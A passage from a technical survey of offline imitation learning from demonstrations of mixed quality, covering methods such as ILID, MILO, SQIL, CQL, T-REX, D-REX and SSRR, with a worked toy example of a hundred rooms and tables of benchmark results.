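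A second stage raised this to between 88 and 99.9 per cent, but it requires trials in the environment, so the full method is not offline. It also uses the true share of good samples, which a user would normally have to guess. With this second stage, LEOS-IL achieved a return of 5,932 on the Ant task with the six poor demonstrators, compared with 1,473 for cloning all the samples. An established imitation method trained only on the good samples reached 5,542. On the other three tasks, LEOS-IL came within 16 to 20 per cent of that method.

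## Learning from where non-expert actions lead

Most weighting methods score a recorded action by how closely it resembles the expert's. But each transition (a state, an action and the next state) also shows where the action led, and that information is accurate even if the action was a mistake.

This information is useless in the hundred rooms, because either door ends the episode and no later state shows which one was rewarded. Suppose instead that each recording continues for one more step, and that the rewarded door in every room opens onto the same courtyard while the other opens onto a street. All ten expert recordings then end in the courtyard. A learner can go through the non-expert recordings of any room, find those that also end in the courtyard, and copy the door they used. At p = 0.4, about 40 of the 100 recordings in each room qualify, and the policy scores 1. The expert recordings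 still cover only 9.6 rooms on average, but they show that the rewarded door leads to the courtyard, and the learner can use that to find the rewarded door in the other rooms.

### Actions that lead to the expert's states

ILID, the method of *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, applies this idea to longer tasks. It assumes that in a state the expert never visited, an action that leads to a known expert state is better than a random one, because the policy knows what to do from there. The method has four steps:

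1. Train a discriminator on states alone, without actions, to tell the expert's states from those in the combined dataset.
2. Mark every state in the non-expert data that scores above a small threshold.
3. From each marked state, go back up to K steps along the same trajectory and add the state-action pairs found there to a selected dataset.
4. Clone from the combined data with density-ratio weights, as ISW-BC does, and also from the selected data, but only in states that do not look like the expert's.

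The restriction in the last step keeps selected actions from competing with the expert's own actions in the same state. Without it, training became unstable. In the original rooms, no state comes before another, so step 3 selects nothing and ILID reduces to ISW-BC.

A theorem supports the assumption for environments without randomness. Suppose the learner has N_E expert trajectories and M extra transitions, each leading in one step from a possible starting state to one where an expert demonstration begins. The imitation gap is then at most

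|S|H / (e(N_E + M)) + (δ + 1)√(|S| / (eN_E))

Here e is Euler's number, and δ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states. With enough extra transitions, the first term vanishes, which removes the explicit dependence on the horizon H. This helps only if the starting states are similar in value, because δ can be as large as H.

The experiments used 1,000 low-quality trajectories per task and between 1 and 25 expert ones. In the MuJoCo tasks the low-quality trajectories came from a random policy. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100, the average scores were:

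| Tasks | Cloning, expert-only | Cloning, mixed | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (4) | 2 | 10 | 37 | 38 | 56 |
| MuJoCo from images (4) | 16 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 48 |
| AntMaze (3) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 59 |
| Adroit robot hand (4) | 12 | 1 | 13 | 9 | 45 |
| FrankaKitchen (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Robomimic from images (3) | 21 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 56 |

ILID scored best on 20 of the 21 tasks, all but Hopper. The gap is widest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze. DWBC and ISW-BC learn mainly from samples close to the expert's one route, so they learn little about what to do when the robot strays from it. ILID can join pieces of other trajectories that lead back to the route.

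ILID still needs some non-expert trajectories to reach states that the expert also visits, because it selects data by tracing back from those states. The selection ignores how long a trajectory takes to reach them, so a wandering route counts as much as a direct one. As K rose from 1 to 100, performance improved at first and then levelled off, so ignoring the length of the route did less harm than one might expect.

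### Practising inside a learned model

Instead of selecting actions, a learner can use all the transitions to fit a model that predicts the next state, and then train a policy inside it. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, call their version MILO. It looks for the policy that minimises

max over f of { E_model[f(s,a) + b(s,a)] − E_expert[f(s,a)] }

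The first average is over what the policy does in the model, and the second is over the expert data. The cost function f is chosen to make the policy look as much worse than the expert as possible. The difference stays small for every f only if the policy visits the same state-action pairs as the expert. If the courtyard were added to the rooms, the model would learn where both doors of every room lead, and a policy that matched the expert's visits would have to end in the courtyard.

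The other function, b, penalizes pairs where the model is unreliable. Without it, a policy can exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a falling robot lands on its feet in the expert's posture, the policy may learn to fall. MILO trains several networks on the same transitions and uses the largest disagreement between their predictions as the penalty.

According to the theory, the non-expert data needs to cover only the state-action pairs the expert visits. Chang and colleagues bound the imitation gap by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to H² times the model's average uncertainty over those pairs, and it shrinks as non-expert data accumulates. The second grows only linearly with H and shrinks as expert data accumulates.

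They tested MILO on five MuJoCo tasks with very small expert datasets, only 100 state-action pairs in the case of Humanoid, and a million non-expert steps per task. It came close to the expert on three tasks and beat both expert-only and mixed cloning on all five. They then replaced the non-expert data with data from weaker demonstrators. The scores below are fractions of the expert's performance:

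| Task | Original non-experts | About half as good | Random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to lower coverage of the expert's behaviour, though they used the demonstrator's performance as a proxy for coverage and did not measure it directly. A penalty cannot fix this problem because it keeps the policy where the model is reliable. If the data contains nothing like the expert's running, the model is unreliable where the policy needs to go.

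Predicting images is even harder. In the ILID experiments, MLIRL, another method that depends on a learned model, averaged 34 on the ordinary MuJoCo tasks and scored 0 on each of the seven tasks with camera images.

### Simplifying the expert's actions

*TRAIL* (Yang, Levine and Nachum, 2021) uses the non-expert transitions only to learn a code for each action, φ(s,a), that contains enough information to predict the next state. It also learns a decoder that turns a code back into an action. It then translates the expert's actions into codes and clones those. Actions with the same effect can share a code, which leaves fewer options to tell apart.

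The error bound has one term for predicting the next state, one for decoding, and one for cloning the codes. With |Z| codes and n expert samples, the cloning term is of order

√(|Z||S| / n)

Plain cloning has the number of actions in place of |Z|. If 1,000 possible actions have only 10 different effects in any state, the codes cut this term to a tenth. The other two terms depend on the non-expert data, so more expert demonstrations do not reduce them. They grow if the non-experts rarely visit the expert's states.

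The guarantee covers only which states the policy visits. In the original rooms, both doors end the episode, so a code that keeps only the information that predicts the next state would treat them as one action. The decoder would then choose each door as often as the non-experts did, and the policy would score p, even in the rooms that the expert demonstrated.

TRAIL improved on cloning the expert data by up to a factor of four. On the Ant robot, it helped even when it learned its codes from the movements of a random policy, which is the clearest evidence that the benefit came from the dynamics and not from good actions in the data. TRAIL may have done so badly in the tests by Hoang and colleagues partly because they gave it 1,000 expert steps per task, while Yang and colleagues used 10,000 or 25,000 on Ant. Even with simpler actions, TRAIL still needs enough expert examples to clone.

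### Giving the data rewards

A Q-function can credit an action for leading back to the expert's states, as in ROIDA, but training it requires a reward. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) sets this reward by rule, giving 1 to each expert transition and 0 to every other transition.

SQIL was originally an online method, in which the zeros go to the learner's own new attempts. Its success in games and simulated robots therefore says little about how it performs with fixed data. In an offline version the zeros go to the non-expert dataset, including any good actions in it. SQIL draws half of each training batch from either source, which limits the damage. If ρ_E and ρ_N are a pair's frequencies in the expert and the non-expert data, its average reward is

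ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_N)

A discriminator trained on the two datasets would output the same value. A pair equally common in both gets an average reward of 0.5, and one the expert never produced gets 0.

In the original rooms, SQIL learns the right door wherever the expert recorded one. Elsewhere both doors have a reward of 0, so the policy guesses and scores 0.55 overall. With the courtyard added, records made there have an average reward of about 0.7 at p = 0.4, while those made in the street have a reward of 0. The Q-function propagates this difference back to the doors, so the policy picks the right one in every room.

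ORIL, introduced in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), learns its rewards instead of using fixed ones. It trains a reward function to distinguish expert trajectories from others, labels all the data with it, and then runs offline reinforcement learning. ORIL consistently outperformed comparable behavioral cloning methods, and it improved with more unlabelled data. It was also competitive with methods that had access to the true rewards.

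UDS, a method by Yu and colleagues, is for cases where part of the data has true rewards. It gives the rest a reward of 0. In a task that gives a reward only on success, 0 is correct for every step of a failed attempt and wrong only for the final step of an unlabelled success. According to *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, UDS needs a large amount of data with true rewards, which the usual imitation problem does not provide.

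### Why untried actions look attractive

Once the data has rewards, a second problem appears. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best action in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is over all possible actions a′, including those that nobody tried in state s′. The network has no data on the untried actions, so its estimates for them are unreliable, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then 1.54 on average. If the same thing happens in every later state and γ is 0.9, the overestimate builds up to 0.9 × 1.54 / 0.1, or about 14.

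A learner with access to the environment would soon try the overrated action, get a worse result than predicted, and lower its estimate. Offline training can't make this correction, so the policy ends up preferring some actions because the data contains nothing to show that their estimates are too high.

Conservative methods lower the value estimates for actions with little data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version that subtracts a penalty from the reward at each update. One part of the penalty is inversely proportional to the number of times the action occurs in that state, and the rest is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises untried actions without an explicit count. It adds a term to the training objective that pushes down the Q-values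 of actions in general and pushes up those of recorded actions. SPRINQL includes a conservative term for the same reason.

The penalty favours common actions, which does not always help. If all the non-expert records in the rooms have a reward of 0, the two doors of a room without an expert record differ only in their penalties, and the more popular door has the smaller penalty. A learner with a small count-based penalty would therefore score almost 1 at p = 0.8 but only about 0.11 at p = 0.4, well below the 0.55 that guessing would score.

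### Noisy data with rewards against expert data without

With true rewards, noisy data can be worth more than the same amount of expert data. Kumar and colleagues compare cloning with conservative reinforcement learning in tasks where the total reward of an episode is at most 1, as when a robot earns a reward only for completing its job. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap to the optimal policy is at most of order

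(C − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for cloning

√(C|S|H/N) + C|S|H/N for reinforcement learning

N is the amount of data. C is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the optimal policy to its frequency in the data. With perfect expert data, C = 1 and cloning has the better bound, and no method can improve on |S|H/N in the worst case. For any larger C, the first term of cloning's bound remains no matter how much data there is, while both terms of the reinforcement learning bound shrink to zero as N grows.

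Another result compares reinforcement learning on noisy expert data with cloning on the same amount of pure expert data. The bound grows with √H for reinforcement learning and with H for cloning, provided that the noisy data meets a coverage condition. The condition is that, for some number b, every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits with a frequency of at least b/H makes up at least a share b of the data. Expert data can fail this condition because situations that are rare for the expert are equally rare in the recordings. The noise has to make them more common, for example by pushing a robot off course often enough to record what happens next.

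These bounds describe how the difficulty grows with the horizon, not how large the gap is on a given task. No episode in this analysis can lose more than 1, so a bound of order √H alone excludes nothing. The experiments are better evidence. In three simulated manipulation tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave each method the same amount of data and measured the success rate, in per cent:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy expert data |
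|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The noisy data came from scripted programs with added noise and included failed attempts. CQL used rewards in every column, while cloning never did. Rewards cannot explain the whole advantage, because switching from expert to noisy data raised tuned CQL by another 41 to 62 points. CQL trained on noisy expert data also beat cloning trained on expert data on seven Atari games.

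Tuning matters for anyone who wants to repeat this, as the two middle columns show. Untuned CQL was generally no better than cloning, and often worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it by checking the Q-values for signs of overfitting and underfitting, without running any trials on the task. They gave cloning an advantage by using its best saved policy. Tuned CQL still lost to cloning on some tasks with pure expert data, such as opening a door with a robot hand, where it succeeded in 79.1 per cent of attempts and cloning in 86.3 per cent.

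Reinforcement learning can also outperform cloning on near-expert data if only a few states are critical, meaning that nearly all actions in those states are bad. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but can grip it in only a few. Reinforcement learning can use rewards to learn that most approaches are good enough, whereas cloning has no rewards to identify which details of the expert's behaviour matter.

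The advantage disappears in the rooms because they have neither a long horizon nor any way to recover from a mistake. If the learner knows that exactly one door pays, a record that includes the payment reveals the right door in its room, just as a trial run does. So 100 such records are as useful as 100 expert ones, whatever p is. If all 10,000 non-expert records included payments, the learner would know the right door in practically every room, whether p is 0.4 or 0.8.

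### Predicting from everything, choosing from the best

Some recent robot models need no reward to use bad demonstrations, because they let those demonstrations train a prediction task only. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LDA-1B*, train one network on more than 30,000 hours of robot recordings, simulations and videos of people. It has four objectives:

- choosing the next actions from the current image
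- predicting future images from the current image and the actions
- inferring the actions from the images before and after them
- predicting future images from the current image alone

High-quality demonstrations train all four objectives. Low-quality ones train all of them except choosing actions, and videos without recorded actions train only the last. Inferring actions from a bad demonstration is harmless because the task is to identify which movement caused a change, whether or not the change was desirable.

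Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of the low-quality data on two real tasks, each with 100 demonstrations by people steering the robot. For putting a pen into a box, adding 37 low-quality demonstrations to 63 good ones raised LDA-1B's success rate from 70 to 80 per cent, but lowered the rate for π0.5, a robot model that clones all its data, from 60 to 40. For removing a lid with two hands, adding 34 low-quality demonstrations to 66 good ones raised LDA-1B's rate from 50 to 60 per cent and lowered π0.5's from 50 to 40. All these rates are multiples of ten. If each condition had ten attempts, LDA-1B gained one success on each task, and the two results are only suggestive.

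A larger comparison varied the objectives and the amount of data. With action choice as the only objective, the error in predicting held-out actions fell at first, then rose as lower-quality data was added. With all four objectives, the error kept falling, even when the last addition was video without actions. However, Park and Levine found that error on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to success on the task.

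What the model predicted mattered more than any of this. LDA-1B predicts features that describe objects and their layout, taken from a pretrained image network called DINO. It succeeded in 55.4 per cent of attempts in a simulated kitchen. A comparable model that predicted a compressed version of the pixels succeeded in 20.0 per cent, probably because much of what it learned to predict was lighting and background.

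Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, also separate prediction from choice, in a model that improves by learning from its own attempts. Every valid transition trains the prediction, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. The actions get labels for their relative quality, and the policy trains on good and bad ones alike but acts with the label set to "positive". Zhao and colleagues varied these rules with the same pool of attempts and averaged the success rates, in per cent, over five training runs:

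| Training rule | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| All transitions for prediction, all actions with labels (PAVE) | 87.0 | 45.2 |
| Only successful attempts for prediction, actions as in PAVE | 83.5 | 41.8 |
| All transitions for prediction, only good actions | 83.4 | 41.9 |
| Only good data for both | 82.8 | 40.7 |

Both benchmarks test simulated manipulation under changed conditions, such as different lighting or camera positions. Dropping the failures from the prediction task lowers scores by about 3.5 points, which is good evidence that failed attempts contain something useful besides their actions. Dropping the bad actions lowers scores by about as much. That result is evidence against LDA-1B's stricter rule of keeping poor actions out of the policy's training, at least when reliable labels are available. PAVE gets its labels from the outcomes of its own trials, so it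 does not work in the purely offline setting.

PAVE's gains may come less from learning what actions cause than its design suggests. The predictor inside its policy does not receive the recorded action, so it learns what usually follows a scene. This probably helps by improving how the network represents the scene. A separate network that scores the actions does learn to predict their consequences, but success fell by only 1.5 and 0.9 points when Zhao and colleagues switched that part off.

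## Inferring a reward from demonstrations of different quality

SQIL and ORIL give a transition a high reward because it comes from the expert or resembles expert data. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. A policy trained on the inferred reward can outperform demonstrators who had the right goal but pursued it poorly. Bad demonstrations can also help by showing which behaviour gets low reward.

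### The maximum-entropy objective

Most methods start from the maximum-entropy objective, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, write as

max over r, min over π of { E_expert[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r) }

The first term is the expert's average reward under a candidate reward function r, and the second is the average reward of another policy π. H(π) is the entropy of π, the average of −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy chooses actions at random. ψ is a penalty that restricts the reward function, for example by limiting its size.

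The inner minimisation finds the policy with the highest sum of reward and entropy. The outer maximisation then finds the reward under which the expert compares best with that policy. Without the entropy term, a reward of 0 everywhere would be a solution. Every policy would earn the same reward as the expert, and no reward function can make the expert better than the best policy, because the expert's own policy is among those considered. With the entropy term, equal rewards make random behaviour the best policy, so the reward has to favour the expert's actions.

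In a single room, let one door have a reward of x and the other a reward of 0. The strongest rival picks the first door with probability eˣ/(1 + eˣ), and its reward and entropy add up to log(1 + eˣ). If the demonstrator picks that door a fraction q of the time, the objective (leaving out ψ) is

qx − log(1 + eˣ)

which is highest at x = log(q/(1 − q)). For q = 0.8 that gives 1.39. For an expert who always picks the door, x grows without limit unless ψ stops it.

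The objective therefore assigns higher rewards to more frequent choices, which is a problem with non-expert data. At p = 0.4, it gives the rewarded door a reward of −0.41, which is less than it gives the wrong door. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the same criticism of maximum-likelihood methods in general.

### Why the expert's behaviour leaves the reward open

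Even a perfect expert reveals little about the size of the rewards. Suppose a room has two doors, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the left one. The learner can conclude only that the left door's reward is at least as high as the right door's. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit, but so do 0.51 and 0.50, or 0.5 and 0.5. Equal rewards are consistent with any expert's behavior because they make every policy optimal.

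Longer tasks add another kind of freedom. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start from a known result that every reward compatible with an optimal expert has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s,a)

V can be almost any function of the state. The two terms that contain it, called shaping, cancel from one step to the next over an episode and leave only the value of V in the starting state, which no policy can change. The last term, ζ(s,a), is how much worse an action is than the expert's. It is 0 for actions the expert takes and can be 0 or more for all others. In a state that never occurs in the data, the data don't even determine which actions have a ζ of 0.

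This matters when the situation changes and the learner can no longer just repeat what the expert did. Suppose a room has three doors and the expert's favourite is locked. The learner needs to know which of the other two is better, but the expert never had to choose between them.

### A bound on how much worse a demonstrator is

Poiani and colleagues add demonstrators who are worse than the expert by a known margin. From any state, the second demonstrator's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most ξ. If the second demonstrator always takes the right-hand door, then

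r(left) − r(right) ≤ ξ

With ξ = 0.2, the rewards could still be 0.51 and 0.50, but not 1 and 0. If we draw all pairs of rewards as points in a square, the expert's behaviour rules out half of the square, and the second demonstrator's behaviour rules out 64 per cent of the remaining half.

In general, the bound limits ζ(s,a) to ξ divided by the discounted number of times the second demonstrator takes action a in state s. It has no effect on actions that the second demonstrator never takes. A demonstrator who behaves exactly like the expert therefore adds no information, and neither does a ξ larger than the largest possible return. The most informative demonstrator acts differently from the expert but achieves nearly the same return.

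The non-experts in the hundred rooms, by contrast, lose 0.6 per visit on average at p = 0.4, so a correct ξ is at least 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by the probability of choosing the wrong door, also 0.6, limits the difference between the doors to 1, which was already the maximum. The bound doesn't help here because an upper bound can only rule out large differences, and the true difference is the largest possible.

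A lower bound would be far more useful in the building. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) includes a definition for demonstrators whose shortfall lies between two known limits, L and U. Suppose the learner is told that the non-expert falls at least 0.6 short of the best possible return, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that visitors to each room split exactly 40 to 60 between its two doors. Only one reward function fits, in which the less popular door in every room has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, because any other rewards would make the shortfall smaller. The learner therefore wouldn't need the ten expert demonstrations.

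Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the narrower set of rewards takes at least as many samples as estimating the set from the expert alone, and can take many more if the weaker demonstrators behave randomly. Their analysis assumes the learner can pick any state and see what each demonstrator would do there, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

Kim and colleagues drop the requirement of an optimal expert. Each demonstrator comes with an upper bound on how far it falls short of optimal, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. It always shrinks the set if the new bound is smaller than α/|Z|, where |Z| is the number of state-action pairs in the earlier data and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on pairs outside that data. For example, if the earlier data contains 100 pairs and the new demonstrator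 spends half its time on others, a bound below 0.005 guarantees that the set shrinks, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1.

They also prove that the learner can recover suitable rewards without any near-optimal demonstrator, if the demonstrators are varied enough and their bounds are tight. With tight bounds, a reward with the wrong optimal policy makes some demonstrator look worse than its bound allows, so the learner can rule that reward out. Upper bounds can never exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, though, because every policy is then optimal and no demonstrator falls short. The method therefore needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the bounds.

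### Learning from a ranking

People can often say which of two recordings is better without being able to say by how much. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced, learns a reward from such comparisons. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If R(τ) is the sum of the learned rewards over recording τ, the model's probability that recording j is better than recording i is

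P = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

and the loss is the sum of −log P over all pairs in which j ranks above i. SPRINQL estimates its reference reward with the same loss.

Suppose the learned reward gives the worse recording a return of 3 and the better one a return of 2. Then P = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each return has size 1 − P, or 0.73, so training raises the better recording's return and lowers the worse one's by equal amounts. If a step changes each return by 0.37, they become 2.37 and 2.63, P rises to 0.43 and the loss falls to 0.83. Training continues past the point where the returns are equal, because the loss there is still 0.69, so a single strict ranking rules out a reward of 0 everywhere. States that appear equally often in both recordings cancel out, so training changes only the rewards of states that appear more often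 in one recording than in the other.

A ranking of two poor demonstrators can be enough to solve the hundred rooms. Anna picks the rewarded door 40 per cent of the time and Ben 10 per cent. Suppose we rank all of Anna's recordings above all of Ben's. If the learner can set a separate reward for each pair of room and door, the loss is lowest when each reward is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of Anna's rate of choosing that door to Ben's. That is log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for the rewarded door and log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for the other. With 50 recordings by each visitor in every room, a policy that follows these rewards picks the rewarded door in nearly every room, without any expert data.

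Ranking the ten expert recordings above the 10,000 non-expert ones works less well. In a room without an expert record, both doors appear only in the worse data, so training lowers both rewards. It lowers the more popular door's reward further because that door appears in more comparisons. The policy then picks the less popular door whether the non-experts do better or worse than a coin toss, since the ranking doesn't include that information. It scores about 0.98 at p = 0.4 but only 0.10 at p = 0.8.

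Kim and colleagues point out that a strict ranking is also impossible when two demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different things. They prove that a ranking loss can leave a fixed error in the reward on datasets where their own method's error is arbitrarily small. A maximum-entropy method adjusted for each demonstrator's skill can fail in the same way. They constructed these datasets for the proof, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

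### What T-REX achieved

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three MuJoCo tasks and eight Atari games, using recordings of a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training. For each Atari game, they ranked 12 recordings by true score and cut them into thousands of pairs of short snippets. The reward network's input was only the states, without the game's score or the actions. A new agent then trained in the game on the learned reward for 50 million frames, so only the reward learning is offline. Offline reinforcement learning on the learned reward, as in ORIL, would avoid this online training.

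The new agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best recording, but in Hero it scored 0, compared with 13,235. Each of the agent's scores is the best of three training runs. When Brown and colleagues plotted learned against true return, the two agreed well in five games and poorly in Pong, Q*bert and Hero. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. In Q*bert the agent scored 32,346, against 800 for the best recording, by repeating a trick that appeared in none of the recordings.

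T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. On the Hopper task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of the pairs. With rankings from paid online workers, whose answers were 63 to 88 per cent accurate depending on the game, it still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX removes the need for anyone to rank the recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed this follow-up, which has four steps:

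1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Run it at several noise levels, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε.
3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX's loss, and train a new policy on it.

Comparisons between demonstrations can quickly reduce ambiguity about the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane. If every comparison rules out half of the remaining weights, seven are enough to eliminate 99 per cent. Comparisons between noisy copies of one policy will rule out many of the same weights, so seven is an ideal case.

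D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. On HalfCheetah its return was 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration and −116 for the cloned policy.

D-REX assumes that the cloned policy is better than random. In the rooms, this assumption fails at p = 0.4, where a policy cloned from all the data scores 0.40 and replacing half its choices with coin tosses raises the score to 0.45. D-REX therefore ranks the runs in exactly the wrong order, learns to reward the more popular door, and produces a policy that scores 0.02. At p = 0.8, the order is correct and the final policy scores 1.00. Cloning the mixed data and always taking the most common door gives the same final scores in both cases.

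### Noise that does not lower quality evenly

Even when noise does harm, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, because one wrong action can end a run while another makes no difference. The argument for D-REX relies on the number of wrong actions, which does rise steadily. If the cloned policy is right 60 per cent of the time and there are many possible actions, a 100-step run contains about 40 wrong actions without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1.

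*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) measured how noise affected the performance of trained policies in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. As noise increased, performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, with a position and steepness that varied by task. Such a curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption.

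They trace that assumption to the ranking loss, which uses only the order of the noise levels. If there are three runs and the returns of the best and worst are fixed, the loss is lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them. This holds whether the middle run had 50 per cent noise or 1 per cent. The proof treats each run's return as a separate number. In a real network, runs share states and therefore rewards, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

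Their method, SSRR, fits the curve and uses it as a target. It first trains a rough reward and a policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), in which the reward function learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own runs. SSRR then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. Finally, it trains a new reward function to minimise the average of

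(R(τ) − σ(η))²

A variant of AIRL, Noisy-AIRL, also adds noise in the first stage, so that the rough reward has some experience of bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues report these correlations between learned and true return, averaged over five trials:

| Loss | Source of the noisy runs | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX | Cloned policy (the original method) | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
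| SSRR | Cloned policy | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| D-REX | Noisy-AIRL | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| SSRR | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The two losses give very similar results with runs from a cloned policy, so the new loss alone does not explain the improvement. On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement comes from better runs. On Ant, it requires both the better runs and the new loss, since D-REX's loss does worse with the Noisy-AIRL runs than with the original ones.

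Policies trained on SSRR's rewards reached about 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For both methods, Chen and colleagues picked the reward function that correlated best with the true one, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. They also taught a robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, and its successful shots were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations.

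SSRR still relies on the rough reward to score the noisy runs. Fitting a smooth curve to those scores removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the rough reward consistently favours the wrong behaviour. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) also point out that the damage from noise depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that random actions produce only some kinds of bad behaviour. Their successor method, S3RR, degrades the policy systematically instead, and its rewards correlated with the true ones at least as well as SSRR's.

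### Rankings that a side feature explains

A learned reward can fit every comparison for the wrong reason. If Anna recorded only in the mornings and Ben only in the evenings, a reward for daylight fits the ranking perfectly, even though it has nothing to do with doors. Episode length often causes this problem, because better players tend to survive longer. With a reward of 0.1 for every step, a 100-step recording has a return of 10 and an 80-step recording a return of 8, so the model already assigns a probability of 0.88 to the longer one being preferred.

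T-REX compares snippets of equal length, so a constant reward per step cancels out. The learned reward can still depend on game length, because a screen can show how long a game has lasted. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner. D-REX had a similar problem in Atari games, where the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards for staying alive. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

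To check whether D-REX had learned anything more than survival, they trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every step:

| Game | Best demonstration | Reward of 1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5 | −10 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

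D-REX did better in every game but Pong. Enduro and Seaquest give the clearest evidence, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, however, the survival reward alone was enough to beat the best demonstration, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that a method has learned the demonstrator's goal.

Later work found causes of this problem other than episode length. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that irrelevant features, errors in the comparisons and missing information about the state can all make a learned reward depend on the wrong cause. Training a policy on such a reward drives it towards behaviour that is unlike anything in the comparisons and has a high learned reward but a low true one. *Exploring and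 Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the ambiguity with the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so an agent can mistake running to the right for the goal. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because reaching the coin and running right would both explain all of them, but a recording with the coin on the left would show which one is the goal.

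LEOS-IL, the 2026 method that classifies samples by who recorded them, deals with part of this problem by updating its reward as the policy learns. The reward is −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is good, so it rises from 2.3 at f = 0.9 to 4.6 at f = 0.99. A policy could therefore earn a high reward by repeating a few top-scoring actions instead of doing the whole task. Pan and colleagues' guarantee that maximising this reward recovers the optimal policy holds only under a condition that rules out such shortcuts. In practice, they keep retraining the classifier on the policy's own attempts, labelled as bad, so behaviour that exploits an error in the reward soon loses its high score.

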